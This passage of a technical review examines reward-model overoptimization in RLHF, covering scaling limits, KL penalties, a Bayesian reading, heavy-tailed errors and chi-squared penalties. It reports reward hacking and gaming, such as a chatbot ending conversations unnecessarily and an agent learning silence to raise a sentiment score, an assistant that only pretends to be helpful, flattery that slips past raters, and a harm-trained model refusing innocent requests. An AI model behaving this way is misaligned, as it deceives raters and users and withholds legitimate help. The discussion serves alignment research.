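The usual training statistics were poor predictors of overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy in telling preferred from rejected answers was almost unrelated to its win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

### How little more data buys

Gao and colleagues left open how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer, in the form of an upper limit:

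Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here Δ is the average gain in gold reward over the reference policy, K is the KL budget (the largest divergence from the reference policy that developers allow), and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. The limit comes from a simplified model in which every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p, which is a crude way to express how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another.

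The proof combines two limits. One comes from the KL budget. The reference policy's choice doesn't depend on the rewards, so the reward of its answer is a draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality from information theory implies that a policy within K nats of the reference policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why quality in Gao and colleagues' experiments initially grew with the square root of the KL divergence.

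The other limit comes from the data, and whichever of the two is lower applies. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution. The expected lead of that draw over the average is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), which grows extremely slowly with M.

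Suppose p is 0.01 and a developer has 10,000 comparisons. Then 2pM is 200, ln(1 + 2pM) is 5.3, and the gain can't exceed 3.26σ. With 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6 and the limit is 3.90σ. Ten times as much data therefore raises the limit by about 20%, and the next tenfold increase raises it by only 14%.

To use this extra room, the developer must also optimize harder, raising the KL budget from 5.3 to 7.6 nats. If the budget stays at 4 nats, the limit is 2.83σ with or without the extra data. In this model, a tenfold increase in data therefore justifies about 2.3 more nats of optimization (ln 10 ≈ 2.3). Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimization with no prospect of further gain.

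The limit doesn't predict the fall in quality, though. Aouad and colleagues also show that well-chosen comparisons can come reasonably close to the limit, using a proxy that scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the data. Optimizing such a proxy harder eventually stops improving the policy but never makes it worse on average. So in this model a shortage of data makes the curve level off, and the fall must come from a reward model that is overconfident about answers it has little data on.

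To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, varied the strength of selection, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They then fitted the curve a + b√(ln M) to these peaks.

With noise-free labels, the curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse, so the finding of steeply diminishing returns looks solid. The exact form is less certain, because ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M) for the smallest proxy, though √(ln M) fitted better for the two larger ones when labels were noise-free. When the researchers added noise so that about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, the share of variation explained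 fell to about 95% or 96%. They fitted a and b freely, so they tested the shape of the growth but not the height of the limit.

### How the curves relate to real people

Using a gold reward model in place of human raters makes large experiments affordable, but it excludes rater error, because whatever the gold model prefers counts as good. In the terms of the earlier equation, these experiments measure the gap between R^train and a substitute for R^human, but not the gap between R^human and R*. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and mention the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object as an example of what they leave out.

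In one of their examples, they asked a 1.2-billion-parameter model "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small proxy to select among its answers. From 10 samples, the proxy selected "A sponge", the usual solution to the riddle, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it selected something about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it selected a statement about potholes that let water in and damage passing vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the experiment counts it as the best of the three answers.

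The artificial setup may also understate reward-model error. Gao and colleagues point out that different reward models tend to be similar. Their proxies and gold model all had the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share errors that people wouldn't make. Both a proxy and the gold model may then give a high score to an odd answer that a person would reject.

Experiments of this kind are still common. *APLOT* (2025) and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) both propose more robust reward models and use another reward model as the gold standard in their best-of-n tests. Rafailov and colleagues note that user studies have also examined overoptimization, and cite AlpacaFarm.

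*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses existing sets of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. Choi, Nam and Lee gave more weight to items with high proxy scores, as mild optimization would, and measured how much the average human rating improved. Their formula for the gain is A√KL + B · KL, which is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula with A for α and B for −β. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. Including the second term reduced the prediction error by 8% to 44% at the strongest optimization they checked.

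That was a KL divergence of only 0.1 nats, less than the roughly 0.19 produced by choosing the better of two answers. Many smooth relationships would have this form so close to the starting point. The study shows that developers can forecast the first small gains from human ratings, but it doesn't reach the region where quality might fall. Choi and colleagues also trained a language model with DPO, but scored it with a second reward model instead of human ratings. The trained model achieved about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have given at the same KL divergence.

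Much stronger evidence about real users' reactions comes from a chatbot in everyday use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will give a message a "Love" reaction. The developers trained one version of the chatbot with moderate weight on this prediction and another with aggressive weight. They then randomly assigned users to one of these versions or a baseline, with at least a million prompts for each. Users gave more Love reactions to the versions that put more weight on the reward model.

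So even the strongest optimization had not passed the peak in Love reactions, which the reward model was built to predict. But when the developers read the conversations, they found that the chatbot had begun ending them unnecessarily, especially in the aggressive version. Three versions are too few to trace a curve, and the test had no independent measure of how good the answers were. Still, the fault appeared while real users' approval was rising, so even a perfect gold model of Love reactions would have shown only an improvement.

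## Is preference training a search or an update of the pretrained model?

The critics' argument treats RLHF as a search for whatever scores highest. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the same training as an update of the pretrained model. The pretrained model supplies the prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence), the reward supplies the evidence, and the trained model combines the two. On this view, an answer can dominate the trained model's output only if it scores highly and the pretrained model already gave it a reasonable probability.

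### Distribution collapse

Without a KL penalty, training would maximize the average reward, and the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer to a prompt. If two jokes score 5.00 and 4.99, all the probability goes to the first. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. In practice, the text becomes less fluent and more repetitive, which researchers have observed in translation, summarization, story-writing, dialogue and programming. For example, in 2021 Khalifa and colleagues gave a language model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. The trained model mentioned Paris as often as possible, even though a second mention earned nothing extra.

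Collapse differs from reward hacking because the best policy would still collapse if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues argue that even then nobody would want a language model that produces only the best output. This is convincing for a request like "tell me a joke", but less so for a question with one right answer. They grant that in translation or summarization there is a case for caring only about the best output, but reply that the spread of answers is useful there too. It shows how uncertain the model is, and developers can sample several answers and choose the one that most of the samples agree on.

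### The penalized objective as Bayesian inference

The KL penalty prevents complete collapse because it makes the best policy π* ∝ π0 · exp(r/β), as given earlier. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior probability (the probability after seeing the evidence) is proportional to the prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence. Here π0 is the prior and exp(r/β) corresponds to the likelihood.

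The derivation takes only a few lines. For a fixed prompt, let Z be the sum of π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers y, so that π* = π0 · exp(r/β)/Z. With all averages taken over answers from the policy π, the objective is

J(π) = E[r] − β · E[ln(π/π0)]

= −β · E[ln(π / (π0 · exp(r/β)))]

= −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · ln Z.

The last term doesn't depend on π. Maximizing the objective therefore means making the policy's divergence from π* as small as possible, and the divergence is zero only when the two are identical. Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational inference. (The divergence in the last line is from the target π*, whereas the penalty measures divergence from the reference policy π0.)

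The term "evidence" is a little loose for an arbitrary reward, but it is exact for one choice of reward. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, suggest asking people how probable it is that an answer has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and people think A is 20% likely to be true and B 90%. With β = 1, the weights are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for A and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for B, so B's probability rises to about 66%.

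With β = 0.1, the formula raises each likelihood to the tenth power, and A's probability falls below one in a million. An update this large would be justified by ten independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the first, but there was only one. Hubinger and colleagues describe training with no penalty as an infinite update, which treats the evidence as absolute truth.

Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates deciding what distribution one wants from getting a model to produce it. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot that never swears can define the target as the old distribution with all swearing answers removed and the probabilities of the remaining answers scaled up. The developer can reach this target by discarding every answer that contains a swear word and drawing again, or by training the model towards it. If the chatbot then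 behaves badly, either the target was wrong or the model failed to reach it. Overoptimization can come from a wrong target, in which case a better training algorithm only reproduces the fault more accurately.

### How much protection the prior gives

Supporters of the Bayesian view have a plausible reason to expect less exploitation of the reward model. It learns from comparisons of fairly ordinary text, so its scores for strange text may be meaningless. If the prior keeps the policy close to text that the pretrained model might have written, the reward model only has to be reliable on such text. Pretraining on human writing has already made the model's answers largely sensible, so the reward only has to adjust them.

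The size of β determines how much this helps. Suppose a strange type of answer starts out a trillion times less likely than the usual type. Since ln 10¹² is about 27.6, the strange type becomes equally likely under π* once its score is 27.6β points higher. With β = 1, it needs a lead of 27.6 points, which under the Bradley–Terry model means raters would choose the usual answer about once in a trillion comparisons. With β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, it needs a lead of only 2.76 points, which means raters would prefer the strange answer 94% of the time. A reward model could easily make an error of that size. "Update" and "search" therefore describe the same objective, and as β shrinks, the update moves towards the result of an unrestricted search.

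Bayes' rule also does not protect against false evidence. A jury that completely trusts a lying witness will reach the wrong verdict even if it reasons correctly. In Gans's three-answer example, the ideal update with a small enough β gave nearly all the probability to the worst answer. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, but acknowledge that it is always a proxy for what people want and that language models can exploit its mistakes.

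The prior helps least against errors that people commonly exploit in one another. Flattery, bluffing and popular misconceptions are common in human writing, so a pretrained model already gives them substantial probability. If one in twenty of the reference policy's answers flatters the user, a policy that gives only those answers, in the same relative proportions, has a KL divergence from the reference of only ln 20, or about 3 nats. A policy that threatens the rater would usually diverge much more. The prior can therefore make bizarre exploits rare while doing little about flattery, which may be harder to notice.

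### Does the penalty explain the success of RLHF?

Korbak and colleagues claim that the KL term, rather than reward maximization, seems to account for the success of RLHF. They base this on two findings: reinforcement learning without KL minimization leads to degenerate text, and KL minimization works well without reinforcement learning. Their example of the second is generative distributional control, which trains a model towards a chosen target distribution. Its KL divergence takes the two distributions in the opposite order from RLHF's, and its objective cannot be rewritten as reward maximization.

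This is good evidence about where the fluency and variety come from, but weaker evidence about exploitation, because fluent and varied answers can still be wrong in ways the reward model misses. DPO is a useful test because it aims at the same π* without a reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO still overoptimizes, so removing the loop is not enough to prevent overoptimization.

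Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory gives little guidance on practical settings and doesn't yet explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in line with √KL throughout training. Aouad and colleagues' limit of σ√(2K) has the same square-root form, but it only caps how much a policy can gain within a given KL budget and doesn't describe how reward rises during a single run.

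### Should the model stay close to human text?

Paul Christiano has questioned whether staying close to the pretrained model is a worthwhile aim in itself. He thinks developers should often want a deterministic policy that always picks the output that looks best given what the model knows. If they want ten different samples, they can include diversity in the reward, and there is no particular reason resemblance to web text would produce the right kind. He thinks the better long-term approach is to capture more accurately what people care about and then optimize that. He sees the KL penalty as useful mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

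This answers the argument from collapse quite well. A route planner should give the shortest route every time, without mixing in longer ones for variety. But Christiano's approach depends on eventually having a reward worth optimizing. Someone who doubts that people will ever give reliable feedback on whether a complex answer is true has a good reason to keep the model near existing text. Hubinger and colleagues take a view like this, noting that a reward may make sense only up to a point, beyond which maximizing a rater's confidence could become adversarial.

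So the disagreement is mostly about future feedback. If rewards become accurate, a strong prior will suppress good answers as well as bad ones. If rewards remain systematically wrong, the prior will limit the damage, though it can't distinguish a fluent true answer from a fluent false one.

Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the overoptimization study by Gao and colleagues, expects that as long as training changes the policy only a little, any method will work if it raises reward reasonably well and controls how far the policy moves. With suitable settings, developers can even drop the KL term, because PPO limits each step anyway. Hubinger and colleagues similarly think the difference between an explicit penalty and early stopping may not matter much, although they don't believe the Bayesian proof covers early stopping. If they are right, developers need some limit on change, and the exact posterior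 is one convenient way to describe it. Hilton expects more complications under much stronger optimization, where training has to balance trying new answers against repeating those that already score well.

### Where real training departs from the posterior

π* is the best possible policy for the objective, and a training run only approaches it. Hubinger and colleagues point to mode collapse as a visible difference. A model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning often settles on one successful kind of answer and stops producing others that may be equally good. A model trained to avoid harm, for instance, might refuse even innocent requests. Under π*, two answers with the same score would keep their old relative probabilities, so the pretrained model's variety would survive among them. Its loss suggests that there may be other, less visible departures from the theory.

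Training also departs from the Bayesian description through causal Goodhart, as when a model learns to sound confident without knowing more. Ideal reweighting only changes how often each answer appears, but a real update changes parameters that affect many questions at once. The Bayesian description leaves this failure out because it covers only the probabilities of answers, not the neural network that produces them.

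The theory also needs care when a model acts over many steps. A chatbot that writes a single answer controls all of its output, but an agent that searches the web or runs software controls only its actions, not the results of those actions. Treating high reward as evidence about the whole episode would then make the agent unreasonably optimistic about those results.

Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 1 point, or a gamble worth 10 points with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. Both are equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 1. Naive Bayesian updating on high reward weights each action by the average of exp(r), which is 2.7 for the safe action and about 221 for the gamble, because the rare win dominates the average. The update would make the gamble about 81 times as likely as the safe action, as though choosing it could make the win happen. Reinforcement learning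 with a KL penalty instead weights each action by the exponential of its average reward, which is 2.7 for the safe action and 1.1 for the gamble. The penalized objective sensibly favors the safe action here, but it no longer matches conditioning on a good outcome.

### Helpful, or pretending to be helpful?

Even if training reached π* exactly, developers might not know what kind of model they had produced. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, according to which an RLHF model still predicts text, as it did after pretraining, but on the assumption that some condition holds. For some rewards, the condition is obvious. If a model predicts what a camera will show and earns 1 point whenever a cat is in the frame, maximizing the reward amounts to assuming that there is a cat.

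"Helpfulness" is much less clear. A model rewarded for helpful answers might behave as if the text came from a helpful AI, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it might equally behave as if the text came from an AI pretending to be helpful. Both conditions are consistent with high reward in training. A reward for beautiful images is also ambiguous, since the model could learn about beauty in general, the particular rater's taste, or how someone who wanted the rater's approval would act.

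More of the same data doesn't settle whether an assistant is sincerely helpful or only pretending to be. Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds between two explanations by how many times more probable the first makes that observation than the second does. If both predict exactly the same answers in training, that factor is always 1, so odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a sincere assistant would still be 99 to 1 after a million comparisons. If raters sometimes reward a pleasing falsehood, the feedback may even favour the pretender, because a sincere assistant would have given the less popular true answer.

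The objection shows that good ratings under familiar conditions can't distinguish a sincere assistant from one that is pretending. To tell them apart, developers would need situations in which the two behave differently, and would have to recognize the difference when they saw it. The objection doesn't show that pretence is likely, which depends on the prior and on how the network generalizes. A sincere assistant may well be simpler to learn.

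Gao and colleagues found that their larger policy began with a higher gold score than the smaller one, but optimization then proceeded in much the same way for both. Hubinger and colleagues observe that the conditioning hypothesis would predict this, because a larger pretrained model is a better prior. They add that other accounts of RLHF might well predict the same thing, so the result is weak support for the hypothesis.

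### Who is doing the searching?

"Search" can describe either the training process or the trained model. Training searches in the sense that it changes the model's parameters to raise the reward. The trained model searches only if it represents possible actions, compares their expected results and picks the best according to some goal of its own. A process that selects for high reward needn't produce a model whose goal is high reward. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, for example, but people also care about food, friendship and many other things.

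Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, makes this distinction in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the reinforcement-learning methods used for language models, the reward is a number that the algorithm uses to update the model's parameters, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. The model doesn't automatically know about the reward, let alone value it. Turner therefore rejects the inference that a sufficiently capable agent trained on reward will, by default, try to maximize it.

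Training can miss an exploit that would earn the highest reward, because the algorithm can strengthen only behaviour that the policy produces. If a trick has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each answer and a run generates ten million answers, there is about a 1% chance that the trick appears even once. The trained model may therefore never use a trick that the ideal policy π* would use constantly. The trick's rarity offers less protection when the policy can reach it through small steps that each earn a little more reward than the last.

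Turner's argument undermines confident predictions that a trained model will scheme to increase its own reward. It doesn't undermine the five-step case against RLHF, which requires only the training process to search. His argument is also about what happens by default, so it doesn't rule out that some training produces a model that reasons about how raters will judge it. Such a model could find exploits that ordinary sampling would almost never reach, so their low probability under the reference policy would be weaker evidence that the risk is low.

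### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If training mostly reweights what the pretrained model could already do, the pretrained model should be able to solve the same problems as the trained model, given enough attempts. Researchers have tested this on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@k with a large k can detect abilities that would almost never show up in a single attempt.

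Yue, Chen and colleagues used this measure in their 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* With one attempt per problem, models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models. With many attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more. The trained models had become more reliable on problems the base models could already solve, but no longer solved some that the base models solved only occasionally. The researchers did find abilities beyond those of the base model in models trained to imitate a stronger model's output.

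Lucky guesses are a concern with this method. In the American AIME mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 63% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. With that many attempts, a correct final answer is poor evidence of correct reasoning. But the same pattern appeared in programming tasks, where random guessing has almost no chance of passing the tests, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

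A team at NVIDIA reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest. Longer and more varied training may therefore do more than the shorter runs suggested, although a finite number of failed attempts cannot show that the starting model had no chance of success.

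Both results are compatible with the formula for π*, under which a one-in-a-billion answer can become common if β is small enough. *ProRL* also shows how a developer can weaken the prior without lowering β. The NVIDIA team periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained model, so each posterior became the next prior. If every round reached its ideal solution with the same reward, k rounds would give π0 · exp(k · r/β), the same as one round with β divided by k. After ten rounds, every error in the reward would count ten times.

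These experiments used automatic checks, so they don't measure how often preference training produces new ways to mislead raters. But they suggest that a developer can start by sampling the pretrained model many times to see which misleading answers it gives and how highly the reward model scores them, because moderate training mainly amplifies what a model already does occasionally. After longer training, or several changes of reference policy, these samples are less likely to cover everything the final model can do.

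## Does the KL penalty prevent exploitation?

Developers add the KL penalty because they assume a reward model is fairly accurate near the reference policy and less accurate further away. To test how much the penalty helps, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size with several penalty strengths, and compared the gold scores at equal KL divergence from the initial policy.

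The penalty brought no measurable improvement in gold score. All the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle earlier on it, which Gao and colleagues compare to stopping training early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

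Early stopping can still help. If the gold score peaks at 30 nats, a penalty that holds the policy there prevents the later fall. But developers have to choose β without seeing the gold score, and a wrong choice stops the policy short of the peak or lets it go past.

Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues don't know why.

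Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers from 0 to 9, and used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for the gold scores. Reward hacking was similar with no KL penalty and with each of four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

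There is some evidence that the penalty does more than stop training early. In theory, replacing the reference policy after each round of training is another way of lowering β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that replacing the reference worked better in practice than lowering β. The paper attributes this to the penalty then keeping the policy close to a region, found in the previous round, where the reward model is good. So the choice of reference policy can affect the outcome, even if the penalty's strength mostly determines when the run settles.

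### Rare answers with enormous errors

Even a very tight limit on KL divergence can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this by writing the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the error.

As in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, the result depends on the tail of the distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Formally, e^(sx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every s > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so one billionaire can hold most of a small town's wealth, while height is light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as average.

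Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed over the reference policy's answers, with an average of zero. Kwa and colleagues construct a new policy as follows:

1. Choose a high threshold t, and let q be the probability that the reference policy gives an answer scoring above t.
2. Raise the total probability of those answers from q to p = c/t, where c is any fixed number, and scale down the probability of all other answers to compensate.
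3. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, because a share of about c/t of the answers now score at least t.
4. The KL divergence is p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]. For large t, the second term vanishes and the first is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/q).

If the tail were exponential, with q = e^(−t), then ln(1/q) would equal t, and the policy would have a KL divergence of about c nats for a gain of c in average reward. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence.

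Suppose the rewards follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has heavy tails. Its standard deviation is about 1.7. Kwa and colleagues use this distribution in an illustration, with p = 1/t^0.8 so that the average reward keeps growing. The last column below gives the largest gain any policy could achieve at the same KL divergence if the rewards were normal with the same standard deviation.

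| Threshold t | Answers above t before | Answers above t after | Gain in reward | KL divergence (nats) | Largest gain if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 40 | 3.8 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 900 billion | 1 in 1,600 | 9.5 | 0.012 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 9 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 63,000 | 23.8 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

In the last row, about one answer in 63,000 scores over a million, and the policy otherwise behaves as it did before training. A developer who read a few thousand answers would probably notice nothing. If the enormous scores are due to errors, the average quality is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the theorem shows only that the optimization may achieve nothing, not that the answers will become harmful.

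The theorem also doesn't show that training will find such a policy. With heavy-tailed rewards, the sum Z in the formula for π* is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no best solution and the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case quality might grow too. They are more worried about runs in which developers cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it at a target. Once the average reward is large, a policy trained this way can gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by using its limited divergence to improve ordinary answers.

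### Light tails help only if errors are independent of quality

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the average quality of the ideal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The reason is the one behind Gans's result for independent errors. The formula for π* multiplies each answer's probability by exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), and if X is independent of V, the second factor favours lucky errors equally at every level of quality. (The tails must be light enough for the sums to be finite.)

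But real errors probably do depend on quality, and such errors can be exploited even if they average to zero. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly. For answers within one standard deviation of the average, it adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The score is right on average at every level of quality, and both quality and error have light tails. Yet a score above 6 is over a million times as likely to come from one of the middling answers as from an answer whose quality is above 6. Selecting for ever higher scores would never raise quality much beyond one standard deviation above average.

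Kwa and colleagues also use this kind of dependence to reconcile their theorem with the fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. An answer with a large error may have features that raise its score from the reward model but lower its score from the gold model. Kwa and colleagues mention two other possible explanations: OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models too.

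### The tails of two real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. These scores looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

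Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also used an algorithm that changes tokens step by step to raise the score. The best text it found for Starling scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The log-probability of that text under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The heavy-tail theorem requires the opposite, a large gain in reward for a small KL divergence.

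This is reassuring about one mechanism in two fairly small models. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that its errors are light-tailed. Rewards from other sources could well be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, whose profits include rare, very large gains.

A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, so developers can rule out this mechanism by limiting scores to a fixed range. (This might create a new problem if the true stakes are unbounded, since the trading agent would ignore the difference between a large loss and ruin.) But the judge in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues gave scores from 0 to 9, and the policy still exploited it at every penalty weight, so exploitation doesn't require extreme scores.

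### Staying close to a model of people

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy, which is only an imperfect model of the people whose writing it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to such a model without behaving like those people.

Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the reference policy gives it a probability of 0.1% because it lacks enough evidence to rule it out. The reference policy is still an excellent imitation of people, with an error of only 0.001 nats. Yet a trained policy can take the harmful action every time at a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference policy, even though its divergence from people is infinite.

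Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealized predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that predicts human behaviour well has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and maximizes reward from then on. The variant needs only a little extra code to describe the event and the reward and to search for the best actions. Past data cannot count against the variant because its past predictions were identical, so the predictor must give it significant weight.

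A trained agent can exploit this by waiting for the event and then following the second program. If the extra code takes 100 bits, the switch adds at most about 69 nats to the KL divergence, however long the agent acts afterwards. More training data barely helps. Some simple events that had never happened will appear in the new data, but the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows extremely slowly.

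No real language model works like this predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested a weaker version of the idea with Mixtral, an open language model. A trained agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment model scored how positive each of the student's replies was, and the agent received that score as its reward. They chose a reward that plausibly goes with good conversations but that nobody would want to maximize.

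An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. The experiment therefore used a hard limit on KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and silence left room for many more replies. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once a transcript contains several silences, Mixtral itself predicts more of them.

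GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even that share of real conversations. If they are right, the agent moved further from the people the model imitates than from the model itself.

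In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, empty replies were at least as common, even though the divergence per token was lower. This matters because developers usually apply the penalty token by token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The average per token can be small even when a switch to bad behaviour adds a lot of divergence, because continuing that behaviour can add very little.

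Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of the data assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible explanations is correct, limiting divergence from this policy also limits divergence from the people's behavior. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this policy for a large language model.

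### A penalty that grows faster

A simpler proposal is to keep the reference policy and penalize unusual answers more heavily. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π0 over the policy's answers, while chi-squared divergence (χ²) averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If a policy always gives an answer that had a probability of one in a thousand under the reference policy, its KL divergence is 6.9 and its χ² divergence is 999. If the answer were a thousand times rarer, the KL divergence would only double, but the χ² divergence would rise to nearly a million.

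Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this measure. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. Let P be the policy's gain in proxy reward and G its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

G ≥ [P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r.

In Gans's three-answer example, the correlation is about 0.88. With β = 0.1, P is 0.60 and χ² is 0.36, so the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.36 standard deviations. That raises average acceptability from 0.74 to at least 0.80, and the actual value is 0.82. If the policy always gives the worst answer, χ² is 49, and the formula guarantees only that acceptability is at least 0.37. The actual value is 0.40, close to that minimum.

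The guarantee requires finite variance but not independent errors or light tails, which makes it more useful than the favourable theorem for KL divergence. It shows that a policy with a positive right-hand side has improved, but not that any improvement is possible. To use it, developers need to know r, which means measuring true quality on a sample of the reference policy's answers. If they use ordinary ratings instead, the formula only guarantees higher ratings, so it covers reward-model error but not rater error.

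Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. These are the median true rewards over five runs, using the best strength they found for each penalty:

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| Trained without a penalty | 9.16 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Trained with a χ² penalty | 16.94 |

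Each penalty prevented a large loss. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared runs at the same KL divergence, because stopping the unpenalized run early might also have prevented the loss. The χ² penalty's advantage of 0.13 over KL is small compared with the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, though the χ² runs varied much less. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which developers of a real system don't have.

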